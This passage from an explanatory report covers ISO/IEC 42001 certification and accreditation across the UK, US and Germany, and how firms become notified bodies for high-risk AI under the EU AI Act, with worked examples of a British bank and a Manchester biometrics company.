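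A second accreditation might also protect a certifier if other countries stop recognising its first. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS (2026), attended Global ACI's April meetings only as an observer, because it could not join until Global ACI had changed its statutes. DAkkS could keep using the old marks in the meantime, so certifiers suffered no obvious harm. None of the certifiers discussed here has given such protection as a reason for seeking a second accreditation.

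### An American certificate in Britain

Suppose a British bank wants to buy contract-review software from an American company, and the company presents an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an ANAB-accredited certifier. The bank can look up the certifier in ANAB's online directory, which it can filter by standard. It may also find the certificate in CertSearch, an international database of accredited management system certificates.

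If the details are correct, the bank can trust that ANAB has assessed the certifier's competence and impartiality, and that UKAS accepts ANAB's work as reliable under the worldwide arrangement. British government policy also treats the two accreditations as equivalent here. The bank has no particular reason to doubt the certificate just because it is American.

The bank may still refuse the certificate, since no law obliges it to accept one. But if its tender accepts accreditation from any signatory to the arrangement, the bank should accept ANAB's, at least on the looser reading of such clauses. If the tender specifies UKAS accreditation, the supplier may need a new certificate. A certifier with both accreditations might be able to arrange this without a complete new audit, which is another reason for certifiers to hold more than one.

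Even if the bank accepts the accreditation, it may also find the certificate insufficient, for instance because its scope leaves out the contract software. Canada's pilot led to the conclusion that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general and that higher-risk uses need an additional scheme with testable criteria, as forestry and food safety already have. Until such a scheme exists for contract review, the bank would have to ask the supplier for test results, or run the software on some of its own contracts and count the mistakes.

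## The European Union: notified bodies under the AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary in the EU, as it is in Britain and the United States. But the EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires a conformity assessment of every "high-risk" AI system before its provider can sell it. (The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name.) A notified body, which is an outside firm approved by an EU member state, must carry out some of these assessments. A firm based in Britain cannot become a notified body, even if UKAS has accredited it.

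### When a provider needs a notified body

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometrics, hiring and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. AI that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, counts as high-risk if that law requires outside assessment.

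For most Annex III uses, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation and then declares that the system complies. *Article 43*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, prescribes this procedure, called internal control, for points 2 to 8 of the annex. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore does not need a notified body.

Point 1 covers biometric systems that identify people remotely (in a crowd, for example), sort them into categories by their physical features, or recognise their emotions. Providers of these systems may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt instead. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, as all of them must until the standards exist.

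The standards are late, which is one reason the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, most of which would have applied from August 2026.

| AI system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
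| Other uses in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A | Depends on the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |

Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, manufacturers keep this option only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

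Jacobs, Kuch and Deu, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, criticise this reliance on product law because the resulting risk classification neglects dangers specific to AI. Product laws generally decide which products need outside assessment based on physical hazards, so a product that seems harmless enough could avoid assessment even if the AI in it behaves unpredictably.

The Commission's AI Office has a role when a provider builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model. If the system needs outside assessment, as an emotion recognition tool might, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body that the provider pays directly. This arrangement does not cover AI in Annex I products.

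### How a firm becomes a notified body

A firm applies to become a notified body through the notifying authority of the member state where it is established. According to Article 29, as published on ai-act-law.eu, it must describe the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI it claims to be competent to assess. It must also attach an accreditation certificate, "where one exists", from a national accreditation body, showing that the firm meets the requirements of Article 31. A firm without a certificate can submit other documentary evidence.

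Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 attests that a firm can audit management systems. Even when it comes from an EU accreditation body, as BSI's Dutch accreditation does, it does not show that the firm meets the separate requirements for notified bodies listed in *Article 31* on the AI Act Service Desk. Notified bodies must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and may not offer consultancy that conflicts with this independence. They need liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability. These requirements resemble those in ISO/IEC 42006, but notified bodies must also have permanent access to enough staff with experience of the relevant types of AI system, of data, and of the Act's technical requirements.

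The notifying authority then assesses the applicant. Under Article 28, a member state may give this task to its national accreditation body, so the same organisation can accredit a firm and assess it under the AI Act. The people who carry out the assessment must not also decide on the application.

Member states can build on their existing arrangements for approving notified bodies. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, already approves these bodies for radio equipment and takes on the corresponding AI work, according to its *Notification*.

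If the firm passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states through an electronic tool. The notification must include full details of the firm's activities and the evidence of its competence (Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* reproduces the rules). The Commission and the other states have two weeks to object if that evidence is an accreditation certificate, and two months if it is something else. Accreditation is therefore optional but saves time. The firm can start work if nobody objects; otherwise, the Commission consults those involved and decides.

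The Commission gives each notified body an identification number. It must also publish a list of these bodies, which it does for product laws in a database called NANDO. Under Article 35, a body keeps the same number for every law it works under, so a firm that has assessed lifts for years may have a genuine number but no authority to assess AI. Customers can check whether the firm is listed under the AI Act itself, and for which activities.

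Regulation 2026/1744 added a list of codes for those activities, which both applications and notifications must use. Eleven codes correspond to the product laws in Section A of Annex I, and three to the kinds of biometric system. Others describe the technology, such as whether a system processes text, sound or images, or uses generative AI. "Agentic AI" comes under a code for emerging technologies. A notified body for facial recognition in video would need AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and probably AIH 0204, for machine learning on images and video. These codes are far more informative than the four client roles in UKAS's schedule for BSI.

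### What UKAS lost and what it kept

A British firm faces two obstacles to becoming a notified body under the AI Act. Article 31 requires a notified body to be established under the law of a member state. And since 1 January 2021, the EU has not treated UKAS as a national accreditation body under Regulation 765/2008, which defines accreditation in EU law.

On 27 January 2021, less than a month after the Brexit transition period ended, EA (2021) explained that UKAS certificates no longer prove "accreditation" in the regulation's sense. The EU's regulatory system also no longer recognises certificates and reports from firms that UKAS has accredited. Besides notified bodies, EA mentioned emissions trading, food and feed, and the EU's cybersecurity law.

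UKAS kept its voluntary recognition under EA's own arrangement. According to the same statement, the other signatories will declare on request that certificates from UKAS-accredited firms are as reliable as those from firms they accredit themselves. A German company choosing a supplier may find such a declaration useful, but a notifying authority cannot accept it in place of an accreditation certificate.

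The exclusion therefore has nothing to do with the quality of UKAS's work, which its European counterparts continue to vouch for. Even if the EU recognised UKAS again, a UK firm would still not meet the requirement to be established in a member state. An Irish firm accredited only by UKAS would meet that requirement, but it would need an EU accreditation or other evidence of its competence.

### Ways around the bar

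Under an exception in Article 39 of the Act, firms from a country "with which the Union has concluded an agreement" may be authorised to do the work of notified bodies if they meet the requirements of Article 31 or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The accompanying recital, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* reproduces, refers to the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization and to mutual recognition of assessment results.

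Article 39 does not specify what kind of agreement is required, but British firms would probably need a new one that covers assessments under the AI Act. The UK and the EU have had a trade agreement since December 2020, and its chapter on technical barriers to trade deals with conformity assessment and accreditation. This might be enough on a very literal reading of Article 39, but the recital refers to agreements on mutual recognition, and EA concluded in 2021 that the trade agreement did not restore recognition of UKAS-accredited firms. Even a new agreement would not guarantee British firms authorisation, because Article 39 provides only that they "may be authorised".

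A subsidiary in the EU is the more practical route. UKAS notes that British firms could continue as notified bodies after Brexit if they had moved their notified body operations to a member state and gained accreditation there. Article 31 covers where a notified body is established, not who owns it, so British firms can take the same route for AI.

The subsidiary can have others, possibly including colleagues in Britain, carry out tasks on its behalf, but it remains responsible for the work and must have enough competent staff of its own to evaluate it. Norway would not have been a safe choice of country for the subsidiary in June 2026, when the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area were still examining whether to incorporate the Act into their agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute.

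UK-based notified bodies cannot use Northern Ireland as a route to the EU market. Northern Ireland follows EU rules for certain products, and a UK-based notified body can assess goods for sale there. The manufacturer then adds a UKNI mark to the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, and the EU does not accept goods that carry both. A new EU law such as the AI Act applies in Northern Ireland only once the UK and the EU have agreed to add it. Even then, a UK body's assessment would be valid only in Northern Ireland.

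EA's *Acceptance of Conformity Assessment results* (2021), which it coordinated with the Commission, rules out any equivalence between the CE mark and UKCA, the British product mark. EU notified bodies cannot base their decisions on UKCA certificates, but they can use individual tests that an accredited British laboratory has carried out to international and harmonised standards. They must be competent in those tests themselves, assess the results and validate the reports.

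### Will there be enough notified bodies?

*Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reported a warning from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, that a shortage could "massively hinder" the Act. In a later statement on the plans to amend the Act, Team-NB said it expected designation procedures to begin only in early 2027, which would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and then assess all the devices. It predicted bottlenecks towards the deadline, and more complex assessments because the harmonised standards are late.

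Team-NB's members would benefit from easy designation, but its concern about delay is plausible. Germany's upper house cleared the country's implementing law only in July 2026, and TÜV-Verband immediately called for the notification process to be built up quickly in *KI-MIG* (2026). TÜV-Verband represents German testing companies, which would also benefit. The Commission plans guidelines on designation, according to a document on the parliamentary database IPEX.

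Regulation 2026/1744 is meant to speed up designation. A firm that wants to be designated under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and go through one assessment, provided that the product law has such a procedure. A firm that works under several product laws needs to apply under the AI Act only once.

Existing notified bodies for Section A products also gained interim powers to assess high-risk AI in those products. They qualify only if their earlier designation included a check of their independence and competence against the relevant parts of Article 31. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

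According to the regulation's preamble, the interim powers last for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so they would end about six months before the duties for products begin. The powers would help manufacturers that want an early assessment, but not those that wait until summer 2028. The article sets only the deadline for applying, not the date when the powers end, so it is unclear whether a body that applies in January 2028 and waits months for an answer may continue in the meantime.

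Demand may also be lower than expected, because lawmakers are still changing which products the Act covers. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which lists products governed largely by their own laws, and required the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules. Medical devices stayed in Section A, but in September TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned that a separate reform might remove them from the Act. In December the TÜV-Verband criticised the European Parliament's health committee over the same reform, arguing that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. If medical devices leave the Act, many of Team-NB's members may never need designation under it.

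### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

The European standards bodies have adopted the text of ISO/IEC 42001 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, but adoption alone does not make it a harmonised standard for the Act. The Commission must also cite it in the Official Journal for that purpose. Following a European standard creates a presumption of compliance only after this citation, and only for the requirements the standard covers.

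ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act also differ in content. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own AI objectives and choose which controls to apply, with reasons. The Act sets out what each high-risk system must achieve in areas such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system designed to keep its products in line with the Act, including procedures for testing its AI systems, monitoring them after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, drafted a separate standard for this, prEN 18286, which strongly suggests that ISO/IEC 42001 is not sufficient. They put the draft out for public comment in October 2025.

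An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier may never see a client's code or data, but Annex VII of the Act entitles a notified body to the training and test data where relevant. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run its own tests, and as a last resort it can demand access to the model.

The certificate is still useful preparation, because a company that already keeps records of its AI risks, data sources and responsibilities has less to write for Article 17. However, the notified body will examine those records itself and does not have to accept the certifier's conclusions.

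### A British biometrics company

Suppose a company in Manchester makes software that searches live camera footage for people on a watch list. It has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a UKAS-accredited certifier, and a football stadium in Spain wants to buy the software. (Data protection law may rule out the stadium's plans in any case, but assume that it does not.)

The Act applies to the company, although it is British, because it is placing a system on the EU market. The company will need an authorised representative in the EU. The text in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws, confirms that the Act also covers such representatives. The software is high-risk because it counts as remote biometric identification. A gate that only checks whether ticket holders are who they claim to be would not fall into this category.

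If the company lawfully sells the software in the EU before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until the design changes significantly, at which point the full requirements apply. This exemption may not last long, since companies often update facial recognition software. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

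If the first sale comes later, the company can assess the software itself, without UKAS or a notified body, provided that harmonised standards cover all the requirements and it has applied them in full. Otherwise it needs a notified body with the code for remote biometric identification. The interim powers do not apply here, because they cover only AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

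The company may choose a notified body in any member state, including an EU subsidiary of its British certifier if the subsidiary has the right designation. The company should book early, since the deadline for biometrics providers falls eight months before the one for manufacturers. It can offer the notified body its management system records, along with any error rates that an accredited British laboratory has measured to an international standard.

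Once the software passes, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. If the customer had been the Spanish police, a market surveillance authority would have acted as the notified body, and the company could not have chosen one itself.
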